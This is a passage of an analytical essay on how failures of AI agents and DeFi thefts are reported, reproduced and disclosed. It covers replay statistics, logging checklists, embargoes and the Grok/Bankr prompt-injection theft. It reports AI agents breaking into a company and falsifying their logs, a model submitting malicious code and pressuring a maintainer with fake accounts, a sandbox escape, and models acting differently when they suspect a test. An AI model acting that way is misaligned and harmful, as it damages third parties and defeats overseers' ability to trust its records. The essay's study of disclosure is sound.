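The investigation's independence is open to question because OpenAI, the company under investigation, could edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that they worried about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and editing. In the report's favor, OpenAI twice responded to complaints about missing data by providing more. The findings therefore deserve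 a good deal of trust, but readers shouldn't take the report's lack of comment on OpenAI's safeguards as approval.

### When the tester is part of the story

OpenAI built the agents, ran the test and controlled the evidence. In another case from July 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute shared those roles. During a cybersecurity test by the Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute said no harm resulted.

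UK AISI and Anthropic both published accounts of the incident in October. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines a test that AISI itself had run with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organizations were partly responsible for what happened, but they had reasons to conceal different facts.

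The Institute could also replay the scenario, which Wijk and colleagues couldn't do. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, even though, when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. No log of the original event could have shown this. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how they would behave if they thought the situation was real.

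### Fixes without a CVE

The Hugging Face incident also shows which flaws get a public identifier (a CVE). OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that companies can install on their own machines, and OpenAI reported the flaws to its developer, JFrog. Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, noted that JFrog's release notes for a new version listed eight CVEs. Other companies that run Artifactory could then check whether they had an affected version and update it.

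Hugging Face's notice says the company closed the flaws in its own service but gives no CVE for them. Customers had nothing to install. The agents' willingness to attack another company doesn't fit the CVE system, because a CVE identifies a flaw in a product, not a behavior a model learned in training.

OpenAI handled some of the other victims privately. In its July 28 update, OpenAI said that agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It promised to notify the services directly. In its technical report, it referred to one of them only as "Organization 1" and said it had found no harm to that company's systems beyond the use of one customer's account. A private notice seems reasonable in a case like this, since the account's owner needs to act and the service's other customers probably don't.

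Silence is harder to defend when customers might need to check something themselves. Microsoft fixed two flaws in its Copilot assistant on its own servers but handled their disclosure differently. It issued a CVE for the email attack that researchers demonstrated in June 2025. Two months later, the security researcher Zack Korman reported in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025) that Copilot could sometimes read a file without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log, which records who has opened what. Microsoft told him that it would not issue a CVE and had no plans to inform customers.

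Microsoft said it did not issue a CVE because customers received the fix automatically and it had rated the flaw "important", one level below the "critical" rating at which it issues CVEs for flaws of this kind. Such a threshold has some merit, since issuing a CVE for every change on a vendor's servers would make it hard to find the ones that require customers to act.

But the fix could not restore entries Copilot had never written. A hospital that had relied on its audit log to rule out that an employee had looked at a patient's file would need to know that the log might have gaps, even though it had no patch to install. A short public notice giving the affected dates would have been enough, with or without a CVE.

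Some vendors may not regard the problem as a flaw. A vendor that blames users for what they show an AI tool, as GitHub generally does, might make a prompt injection harder in its next update without seeing a flaw to announce.

Silent fixes also make the public record less complete. Kumar and colleagues don't require a CVE for a record or treat a missing one as evidence that no flaw existed, but they do need a public source. Korman's case is public only because he wrote about it himself. If a vendor fixes a flaw quietly and the researcher says nothing, perhaps because a bounty's terms forbid disclosure, the flaw won't appear in the registry.

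## Can outsiders reconstruct and repeat an agent failure?

Anyone who doubts an explanation of a DeFi theft can usually run the theft again on a private copy of the blockchain. Outsiders can rarely do this with an agent failure, because they lack the records and often the model. Even the company that runs the agent may get a different result when it tries.

### What a replay needs

A transaction always has the same effect on a given state of the ledger, which is why TxRay, a system built by Wang and colleagues, could reproduce past thefts. The manual page *cast run*, for the developer tool Foundry, describes a single command that reruns a past transaction and prints each step. The rerun must account for earlier transactions in the same block, because they may have changed a price or a balance. An older version of Foundry's manual warns that a shortcut that ignores them can give a different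 result.

An agent's next step depends on more things:

next step = *f*(*m*, *k*, *c*, *r*)

Here *m* is the exact version of the model and *k* is its settings. The context, *c*, is everything the model can read at that moment, including its instructions, its memory and earlier tool results. The last term, *r*, is the randomness that usually plays a part in the model's word choice. Each step and each tool result become part of *c*, so a different choice early on can change everything that follows. Outsiders rarely have all of *m*, *k* and *c*, and nobody can count on getting the same *r* twice.

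*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the same agent may take different paths on the same task, and that a path can have anywhere from a few steps to thousands. If each step had a 1% chance of coming out differently, two runs of 100 steps would match at every step only about 37% of the time.

A complete log would let an investigator reconstruct a run without repeating it. She could read the email the agent opened and see that the agent forwarded a private file two steps later. But the log covers only one run, and the agent might have forwarded the file without the email. To find out whether the email caused the leak, she would have to run the agent many times both with and without the email, then compare how often the file leaked.

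### How many runs are enough?

If an agent leaks a file in 5% of the runs in which it reads a certain email, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent runs is 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at *n* = 59, so it takes 59 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once.

| Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance of seeing none in ten runs |
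|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 14 | 11% |
| 5% | 59 | 60% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99% |

If an agent fails 5% of the time, a company that repeats the test ten times will probably see no failures and could reject a true report in good faith. Researchers should therefore report how many times they ran the test as well as how often the agent failed. Even then, the estimate may be rough. One failure in 59 runs is consistent with a true rate from below 0.1% to about 9%.

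Showing that a fix worked is harder. If the agent gets through 59 runs without a leak after the fix, the company can be fairly confident that the leak rate is now below 5%. But an agent that still leaked 1% of the time would pass that test 55% of the time, and one that leaked 2.5% of the time would pass it 22% of the time. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 clean runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 5% to 2.5%, it needs about 900 runs each of the old and new versions.

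Repeating a test more times doesn't help if its conditions differ from those of the original failure. If the agent leaked the file because of a note in its memory, and the testers start with an empty memory, they could run it 10,000 times without a leak and learn very little about the original failure. A failed attempt at reproduction therefore doesn't prove that a report is false. A reliable log showing that the agent sent the file is enough to establish that it did, even if it would rarely do so again.

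### What an incident report would have to record

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for what to record. Two editing authors combined input from 23 experts, who seem to be the paper's other authors. These experts work at universities and at companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm, and each contributed within their own specialty. The paper describes no survey, vote or method for settling disagreements, and being an author doesn't imply agreement with every section. The proposal is best read as a well-informed checklist, which the editors call preliminary.

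The checklist has 17 entries, and several come in pairs that compare what the design allowed with what the agent did:

- **Autonomy.** A report should give both the freedom the agent had by design and the freedom it exercised. If an agent writes code that exposes private data, it matters whether a person pressed "approve" before the code went live.
- **Memory and data.** Investigators need to know what the agent read and what it changed. A version number is enough for a fixed document, but they need a full copy of anything the agent itself could rewrite.
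- **Tool use.** The report should list the tools the agent could have used, then the ones it did use, with the exact inputs and replies. Otherwise an investigator can't tell a faulty tool from a sound tool that the agent misused.
- **Delegation.** The report should trace the task back to the person or agent that started it, and record whose permissions the agent was using at each step.

Other entries cover the messages between agents and the model's written reasoning. These matter because every component can work as intended while the combination fails. Public sources rarely include either. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that reporting to AI incident databases is voluntary, so the databases usually lack sensitive records such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Their framework covers errors in how an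 agent observed, understood, decided and acted, and most of these are hard to distinguish using only the outcome. A model's written reasoning helps, though it may not be the true reason for what the model did.

The checklist would be more useful for reconstructing a failure than for repeating it. It has no separate entry for the model's exact version or its randomness settings, perhaps because it concentrates on what distinguishes agents from other AI systems. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which entries should be mandatory, and whether a report's main purpose is to reproduce an incident, support a court case or document what happened.

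### The wallet linked to Grok

A theft in May 2026 shows how much of this information a public ledger can supply. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on the social network X. Bankr is a crypto service whose bot accepts payment orders in ordinary language, including in X posts. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

On May 4, Bankr's bot reported sending 3 billion DRB, a crypto token, from that wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that an X user had posted a message in Morse code. Grok apparently decoded it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot, and the bot treated the reply as an order to pay. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr blaming a prompt injection for Grok's transfer instruction.

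The ledger records how many tokens moved, when, and to which address. Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to the $204,000 in Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026) because they use different prices for the token. Replaying the transaction wouldn't explain the theft, because the transaction already contained the recipient and the amount, and both agents had made their mistakes by then.

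| Question | Public evidence | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What did Grok read? | descriptions of a message since deleted | X's or xAI's copy of the message |
| Why did Grok reply as it did? | none beyond the reply itself | xAI's logs and model version |
| Why did the bot obey? | statements by Bankr's founder | Bankr's code history and logs |
| Who could authorize payments? | conflicting accounts | Bankr's permission and signing records |

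The sources conflict on several of these points, including who held the wallet's keys. Bankr says it doesn't hold them and that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". According to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, the security firm SlowMist calls the wallet custodial, which would normally mean that a company held the keys for the user. Both descriptions could be partly right if another service held the keys and signed at Bankr's request, but the ledger shows only that the signature was valid.

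The wallet also held a membership token that expanded what the bot could do with the wallet. BeInCrypto says the attacker sent the token to the wallet, while CryptoSlate says only that the attacker found it there. An analyst should be able to check who sent it on the ledger, since the transfer would have been a transaction too. The ledger wouldn't show why Bankr let a gift from a stranger unlock larger payments.

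The most important disagreement is over whether a safeguard was still in place. According to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), Bankr's developers had cut off Grok in March 2025 after its replies led the bot to create tokens. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, says a later rewrite of the bot left out the block on Grok's replies. Cequence, a security vendor, says the block was still there but the membership token opened a way around it. Other developers should test that old safeguards survive a rewrite if the founder is right, or check every route to a payment if Cequence is. The founder is better placed to know, but only Bankr's code history could settle the question.

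People also disagree about how the money came back. The founder said the attacker had returned 80%. A group representing DRB holders called the episode theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after the group had obtained his personal details. SlowMist put the recovery at 80–88% and described the rest as an informal bounty.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* relies on two outside articles and qualifies nearly every claim with "reportedly" or "allegedly". It describes the transfer as "reportedly executed", although anyone can confirm the transfer on the ledger. The entry would be more useful to an investigator if it marked which facts came from the ledger and which came from people's reports.

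Neither company would necessarily have a complete record of the failure. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) observes that the company running one agent may not see how its output affects another. xAI's logs might show Grok decoding a puzzle but not the payment that followed, while Bankr's might show a clear order but not the Morse code that produced it. An investigator would have to match the two sets of logs, and their clocks might not be synchronized.

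Saved messages would also let testers repeat the failure in fewer runs. Suppose, for illustration, that Grok produced a usable order in 20% of runs and the bot obeyed such orders 25% of the time. The whole chain would then work 5% of the time, and testers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. With Grok's reply saved, they could test each agent separately, and would have the same chance of reproducing Grok's part of the failure in 14 runs and the bot's part in 11.

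Some fixes work regardless of how a model's output varies between runs. Bankr's support page *Protecting Your Account* now lists a default limit of $500 per transaction and $500 a day. If ordinary code enforces that limit on every route to a payment, it would stop a transfer of this size whatever Grok's output was. Testers could check the limit with a few attempts on each route, but they would need hundreds of runs to show that Grok had become reliably harder to trick.

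### Logs that leak, change or expire

Companies often have good reasons not to share the records that would explain an agent failure. An email agent's context may contain customers' letters, and its instructions may reveal how a product works. The access tokens on the checklist could let a thief into other systems if they still work. Under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, companies should also keep no more personal data than they need, which conflicts with saving everything in case something goes wrong.

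Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit the reporting system itself. Someone might attack a company just to make it file a report that reveals its secrets. Publishing only totals doesn't fully prevent such leaks. Suppose an agency publishes a category once it contains five reports. A competitor could file four false reports. If the category then appeared, the competitor would know that someone else had suffered that kind of incident.

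They suggest different levels of detail for the public, for people trying to reproduce an incident, and for courts. The public version would use broad categories instead of a narrative, because a rare combination of details can identify a victim. But this would also remove much of what makes a DeFi post-mortem useful. For example, if the public report on Bankr had only listed "prompt injection" as the category, readers would not have learned that Bankr had lost a safeguard in a rewrite.

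Logs may also be wrong. A hijacked agent could alter its own records, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of theirs in the July break-in. The usual remedy is to send each entry to a separate system that the agent can't edit. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next entry. A company could post a daily fingerprint of the log on a public blockchain, which would make the log hard to rewrite unnoticed without revealing its contents to the public. None of this helps if the agent sends false entries, or if the software never records an action, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot.

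Logs may also be deleted too soon. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specify that they must record tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. If an attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in September, the logs from January may already be gone.

To repeat a failure, investigators also need the model, which the outside investigators of the July break-in didn't have. A developer could keep a frozen copy of each model version, along with its settings and instructions, for as long as it keeps the logs. A business that rents its model, like Bankr, would depend on the supplier to do this. The websites, people and other agents that the agent dealt with would still have changed, so testers would have to simulate them. The model might behave differently if it recognized the simulation.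 A developer would also have to guard a dangerous model that it might prefer to delete.

Supervised access could solve part of the privacy problem. Investigators would read the logs and run the preserved model on the company's systems, then publish their findings without the underlying data. Readers would still have to trust that the company had shared everything relevant, as they did when OpenAI set the terms for METR and Redwood. The company could make the results easier to assess by letting investigators choose the tests and publish the number of runs and failures. But such investigations are probably too expensive for most incidents. In the OpenAI investigation, the model access alone was worth more than twice what SlowMist says the thief took from Grok's wallet.

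## Does publishing a flaw help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a flaw warns every team that has the same one. It also lets other people check the explanation, which is how investigators corrected the early mistake about Balancer's access controls. But it also shows attackers where to look, and an account detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the failure may be detailed enough for a thief to copy it. Whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers depends mostly on how fast defenders can act and how likely attackers are to find the flaw anyway.

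Suppose 100 protocols share a flaw, each holds $1 million, and an upgrade planned for next month will fix them all. If the finder keeps quiet until then, a thief has a 20% chance of finding the flaw and robbing all 100, for an expected loss of $20 million. If she publishes today, thieves will rob every protocol whose team doesn't act in time. Ten slow teams would lose $10 million, and 30 would lose $30 million. In this simplified case, publishing has the lower expected loss if the share of the money left exposed is smaller than the chance that a thief finds the flaw independently. AI raises both numbers, because it helps thieves find flaws and exploit published ones before slow teams act.

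### Copying the first thief

In August 2022, a mistake in an upgrade let someone withdraw other people's money from the cross-chain service Nomad. Many people then copied the transaction from the public ledger and replaced the thief's address with their own, which they could do without understanding the flaw. Nomad lost more than $190 million.

None of these people needed a post-mortem. A DeFi team can delay explaining a theft, but it can't hide the theft on a public ledger, and seeing the transactions may be all a copycat needs. The same thing happened at Balancer, where copycats appeared almost two hours before the first sound explanation. Visible transactions and public alerts also helped defenders that morning, including StakeWise and Berachain's operators.

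Explanations of an attack matter more when copycats take days to act, as they did after the PancakeBunny theft, because the teams at risk also have time to read the explanations. Sometimes a flaw is public long before an attack. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, a security firm's blog post, reports that the exchange network THORChain lost $10.8 million in May 2026 to a known flaw in the method its operators used to share signing keys. Because the flaw had been published, THORChain had a chance to protect itself, but attackers could also learn about it.

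A theft can also attract attackers who exploit a different flaw. In June 2026, thieves used two unrelated flaws to steal from Aztec Connect, a retired privacy service, twice within a few days, taking roughly $2.2 million each time. The first theft may have alerted others that the abandoned system still held money.

White hats can copy exploits too. According to zkSecurity, two systems in 2026 had set up their cryptography with the same mistake. A thief took 5 ether from one, while white hats used the flaw in the other to rescue about $1.5 million. Together with the decline of flash-loan and reentrancy attacks, these cases suggest that publishing flaws works well for educating defenders but is a much less reliable way to warn them of an immediate threat.

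### Would secrecy work better?

A team can leave a contract's source code unpublished, so attackers can study only the compiled version. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in 2026 that thieves had taken $36.7 million from such contracts in four cases.

Four cases are enough to show that attackers can exploit unpublished code, but not whether such code is safer or more dangerous than published code. That would require knowing how many unpublished contracts exist, how much money they hold, and how many attackers gave up because they couldn't read them. Unpublished contracts are common. About 40% of the recently launched tokens that Xiao and colleagues counted had no verified source, though many of these may have held very little money. Four cases also give only a rough estimate of how often such thefts happen. If they happen at random, four in one period is consistent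 with a long-run average of anywhere from about one to about ten per period. Teams that hide their code may also differ in other ways from teams that publish it, such as getting less outside review.

A team that keeps its code closed can also miss out on free help. On the expert panel in Sui's write-up, Sam Blackshear of the blockchain company Mysten Labs said that AI developers may run early versions of their models on prominent open-source projects and report what they find before releasing the models.

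How long a flaw stays secret depends on how often different people find it. The head of Certora told the panel that a researcher at his firm and an AI model each found seven critical flaws in a client's code, but only three were the same. If the two searches were independent, these numbers would imply about 16 flaws in total (7 × 7 ÷ 3), of which 11 had been found and about five had not. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that a researcher can't assume she alone has found a flaw, and that an attacker may still find one that both she and the AI missed.

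### Ten minutes' warning

The simulation by Xiao and colleagues suggests that attackers' abilities have grown fast. Each agent got a private copy of the blockchain, the contract's source code and up to 60 minutes. It succeeded only if it ended with a profit of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency. To rule out memorized answers, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of them, taking a simulated $4.6 million. A year earlier, the best agents could exploit only about 2% of such contracts.

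Xiao and colleagues also found that takings doubled every 1.3 months, but that figure is less reliable than the success rate because two contracts accounted for 92% of the money. The cost of searching may matter more. Checking one contract with GPT-5 cost $1.22 on average, so an attacker could afford to rescan thousands of contracts whenever someone published a new kind of flaw. The 2,849-contract scan made an average profit of only $109 per flaw. But the number of tokens (units of text) needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. A similar saving on the scan would cut its cost from $3,476 to about $1,040 and raise the total profit to about $2,650.

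The researchers themselves had to decide what to publish. When the developers of one flawed contract didn't reply, they began arranging a rescue with Security Alliance, but an anonymous white hat rescued the money first and returned it to its owners. The researchers later published exploit code for this flaw and for the other one, which a thief had already used. They also released their benchmark, arguing that attackers already had good reasons to build such tools.

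Results from EVMBench, a test based on Code4rena's reports, point the same way. Bankless' *Is DeFi's Security Model Broken?* cites one of the test's developers as saying that models went from detecting 12–13% of fund-draining flaws to more than 70% in six months. The higher figure seems to be the score for exploiting flaws, not detecting them, since the developers' February results put detection much lower. If agents are better at attacking a contract than at giving its owner a complete list of flaws, that is bad for defenders. GPT-5.3 Codex set the higher score, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

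Attackers may not need a flaw to be published. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Willison (2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, on what happened after developers shared a security fix for public discussion. Madhavapeddy said anyone trying to exploit such a fix would normally need a few days, so a release within a week or two was reasonable. This time, his website was receiving probes for the flaw "within about ten minutes".

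Probes like this are common on the web, so the timing alone doesn't prove that someone had read the fix. A probe also isn't a successful attack. But Madhavapeddy showed that a slight hint could be enough for his own AI agents to find a flaw. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that he wants projects to write and release fixes faster.

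Restricting the strongest models gives defenders only a short lead. Willison also quotes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on 100 tasks that involved attacking compiled programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of such skills. Slightly older models never succeeded.

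### Was all of DeFi unsafe?

On May 27, 2026, Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, wrote that he considered all of DeFi unsafe. He argued that coding agents had become superhuman at finding flaws, and that defenders must fix every flaw while a thief needs only one. He had been privately advising friends and family to withdraw their money, even from long-established services such as Aave. OpenZeppelin pointed out that he had left in 2019 and did not speak for the company.

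CryptoSlate's *Have AI agents made the entire $148 billion DeFi sector unsafe?* collected the replies. OpenZeppelin said most of the large recent losses came from stolen keys, deceived staff, forged bridge messages and access problems, not from flaws in audited code. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, also blamed weak internal controls, and said lending protocols now had better monitoring and automatic brakes. Hayden Adams, founder of the exchange Uniswap, thought AI would mainly expose weak code and rushed launches.

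The replies are right about where most of the money went. CryptoSlate counts $635 million in losses from 28 thefts in April, and Drift and Kelp account for about 91% of that. Neither attack depended on finding a mistake in an audited contract. But past losses are weak evidence against a prediction about rapidly improving tools, and the number of thefts fits Aráoz's argument better. zkSecurity cites PeckShield's count of 15 to 20 thefts a month in early 2026, around 40 a month from April to June, and 50 in August. August's losses were $136 million, about half of July's. This pattern is consistent with cheaper attacks on smaller targets, though better tracking could also raise the count, and nobody knows how many of the thieves used AI.

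His advice to leave everything is harder to defend, because the risk differs so much between protocols. Banteg, a developer at the DeFi service Yearn, agreed that attackers had an advantage but recommended older, well-tested protocols over new and exotic ones. Still, depositors have little margin for error. Someone who earns 3% a year and would lose everything in a theft breaks even if the annual risk of theft is 2.9%, before counting what the money could earn elsewhere.

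The dispute also affects what teams should publish. A thief can't copy a six-month deception the way people copied the Nomad transaction, but a detailed account of it could help other teams recognize a similar one. If most large losses are operational, teams can publish full accounts of them relatively safely. Aráoz's concern applies to flaws in code, because a detailed explanation of one can help an AI agent search for others like it.

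### Embargoes under strain

Coordinated disclosure assumes that nobody else will find the flaw during the embargo. If other people find it at random after an average of *T* days, the chance that at least one does so during an embargo of *d* days is 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*):

| Average time until someone else finds the flaw | 7-day embargo | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.4% | 2% | 5% |
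| 1 year | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| 30 days | 21% | 63% | 95% |

A second person who finds the same flaw may be honest. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, jefftk describes a flaw that two researchers reported independently, nine hours apart. He favors very short embargoes, partly because long ones make a flaw seem less urgent and limit who can help fix it.

Some maintainers would go further. In Openwall's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, Jeremy Stanley said he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. A message in the discussion (Openwall, 2026) gives practical reasons for publishing reports as soon as they arrive: overworked teams were breaking embargoes by accident, developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services, and more volunteers could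 help if they could see the reports. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process based on human trust.

A case from October 2026 supports both views. Developers fixed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs perhaps 70% of websites. The security firm Calif had found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, had independently found both. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the companies kept quiet until patches were ready because AI models could quickly turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit.

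PHP was slow to repair the two flaws while they were secret. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one flaw's history to a 2024 audit. Work on it had stalled because every proposed fix seemed likely to break something, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Wiz reported both flaws on August 24, but according to its timeline, PHP didn't begin developing a coordinated fix until September 21.

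On October 20, two days before the planned release, the flaws' CVE numbers leaked online without technical details, and PHP moved the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly posted a video of its exploit working, which helped other people build their own. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) told everyone who runs PHP to update immediately. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

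Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, covers a further dispute, over whether Chainguard, a software security company, was right to have shipped the fixes early. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports didn't hold up. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. If so, at least one attacker may have known about a flaw before most website owners did.

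### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI had coordinated much of the PHP response, and on the day of the release it proposed a general process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use leading AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
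2. Organizations that protect many others get early access. For example, a hosting company might test a temporary defense, or a security vendor might write a filter that blocks the attack.
3. The responders inform governments.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

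Maintainers decide who gets early access based on how many others an organization protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. A recipient might get only the warning signs to look for in its logs, or a working exploit. The group would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers started using it, a public patch revealed it, or slow repairs increased the danger.

Telling more organizations about a flaw protects more users but makes a leak more likely. If each organization has a 1% chance of leaking, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of at least one leak, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. OpenAI is asking for advice on this trade-off and on how long embargoes should last. It also asks whether governments or operators should ever use a flaw to patch their own systems after losing control of them, which resembles a white-hat rescue.

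An embargo with government briefings would be too elaborate for every flaw. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single AI run found and wrote patches for 948 flaws in Linux at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Nobody could run a separate embargo for each one. But when a patch arrives with the report, people don't have to keep the flaw secret for as long.

DeFi could copy the early testing but would struggle to copy the rest. Nobody can patch an immutable contract, so its depositors have to withdraw their money. The team may know them only by their addresses, so it would have to warn them publicly, where attackers can also see the warning. A team that can upgrade or pause its contracts has a better chance of acting before it publishes the flaw.

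### What to publish about an agent

The company that runs a hosted AI agent can often fix it for every user at once, which the developers of an immutable contract can't do. If an email agent forwards files without asking, for example, the company can add an approval step, and then nobody can use the published flaw against its customers. After that, publishing mostly helps other companies, which can check their own agents for the same flaw. Companies that use the same component need some warning before publication, and anyone who runs the agent on their own machines has to install the fix themselves, as PHP's users did.

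Prompt injection has no such repair, and the attack contests showed that one strategy can work in many settings. If an embargo on such a strategy lasted until everyone had fixed the problem, it might never end.

These problems also fit awkwardly into the usual system. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, for example, covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality of data, but excludes jailbreaks and other ways around a model's rules. A malicious email that leaks a mailbox has features of both categories.

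A researcher who discovers such an email has three main choices:

| | What she publishes | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full** | everything at once, including the text of the attack | users and rival companies can act and check immediately | copycats can use it before anyone responds |
| **Delayed** | everything, after a fix or a deadline | the company can protect its users first | others stay exposed, and someone else may find it |
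| **Partial** | the conditions, success rate and defenses, without the text | others can reduce the agent's access | outsiders can't easily check the claim |

Delaying publication makes sense for the missing approval step, and the delay can be short because the company controls the servers. Immediate publication makes sense when attackers are already using a flaw and users can protect themselves, for example by disconnecting the agent from their files. Even then, the first notice can tell users what to switch off without including the attack.

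For prompt injections, partial publication is usually the better choice, but it offers less protection than it seems to. In the 2026 prompt injection contest, entrants needed an average of about 31 attempts for each success, and about 200 against the most resistant model. An attacker with an automated tool might replace the withheld text with fairly little effort. Withholding the text makes the most difference for rare attacks that work on many well-defended agents, which are the ones other developers most need to test. The contest's organizers shared most attacks privately. A lone researcher could do something similar by asking a second developer to repeat her test, then publishing how many runs each of them made and how many succeeded.

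## Who should collect reports on agents, and must companies publish?

DeFi teams mostly publish post-mortems without being legally required to. After a theft, the ledger shows everyone that the money is gone, so a team that stays silent only loses the chance to explain why. Depositors can withdraw quickly, as many did after the Kelp theft, and security firms will explain what happened if the team doesn't. These pressures are weaker when the ledger doesn't show the cause, which may be why Chainflip didn't initially say how its key had leaked.

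### Who would notice?

When an agent goes wrong inside a company's own systems, outsiders usually have no evidence to examine. Rivals can't analyze the logs, and customers can't leave over an incident they haven't heard of. A company is under more pressure to publish when its agent harms somebody who keeps their own records. Hugging Face had logs of the July break-in and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted its role. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, probably only OpenAI could have reported what they did.

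AI companies sometimes disclose incidents voluntarily. The day before it admitted its role in the break-in, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. At that point, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes. KQED points out that Google DeepMind, Meta and others may have had escapes they didn't disclose. Ranking companies by their disclosed incidents would therefore penalize those that disclose.

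Suppose an incident would cost a company $50 million in lost business and legal trouble if the company announced it, and $100 million if somebody else exposed it. Announcing it is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. For a DeFi team that has lost its depositors' money, that chance is close to 100%. An AI company that puts it at 10% expects silence to cost $10 million, $40 million less than announcing the incident. To make disclosure cheaper, a government would have to add a fine of more than $400 million for concealment, make exposure more likely, or make reporting much less costly.

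### Who pays?

A shared reporting service also needs money, and donations have been an unreliable source in DeFi. In a funding round that opened in mid-September 2026, Security Alliance sought a combined $370,000 for its threat intelligence, a public record of audits and a set of security guides. Harrison reported that it had raised $206 by late November. Peter Kacherginsky, who contributes to the intelligence work, drew attention to the figure, and Security Alliance remarked that the thanks it receives for saving people isn't reflected in the donation total. Donations then rose to about $27,000 for the intelligence work and about $10,000 for each of the other two projects. The total was still only 13% of the goal, and none of the projects had reached the 25% it needed to qualify for more money from the revived DAO fund.

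Security Alliance also has donors outside this round, including the Ethereum Foundation and several large investors. But in one week that month, its contributors worked on 85 cases with more than $38 million in losses. The entire $370,000 equals about 1% of those losses. Every protocol benefits from shared intelligence whether or not it pays, so each can leave the funding to others.

The largest AI developers could easily fund a similar service for agents, but they would then be paying the people who receive complaints about them. A compulsory fee that a regulator sets and collects would be more reliable and give the developers less influence.

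### One form, many recipients

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI agent first has to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The paper also found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw.

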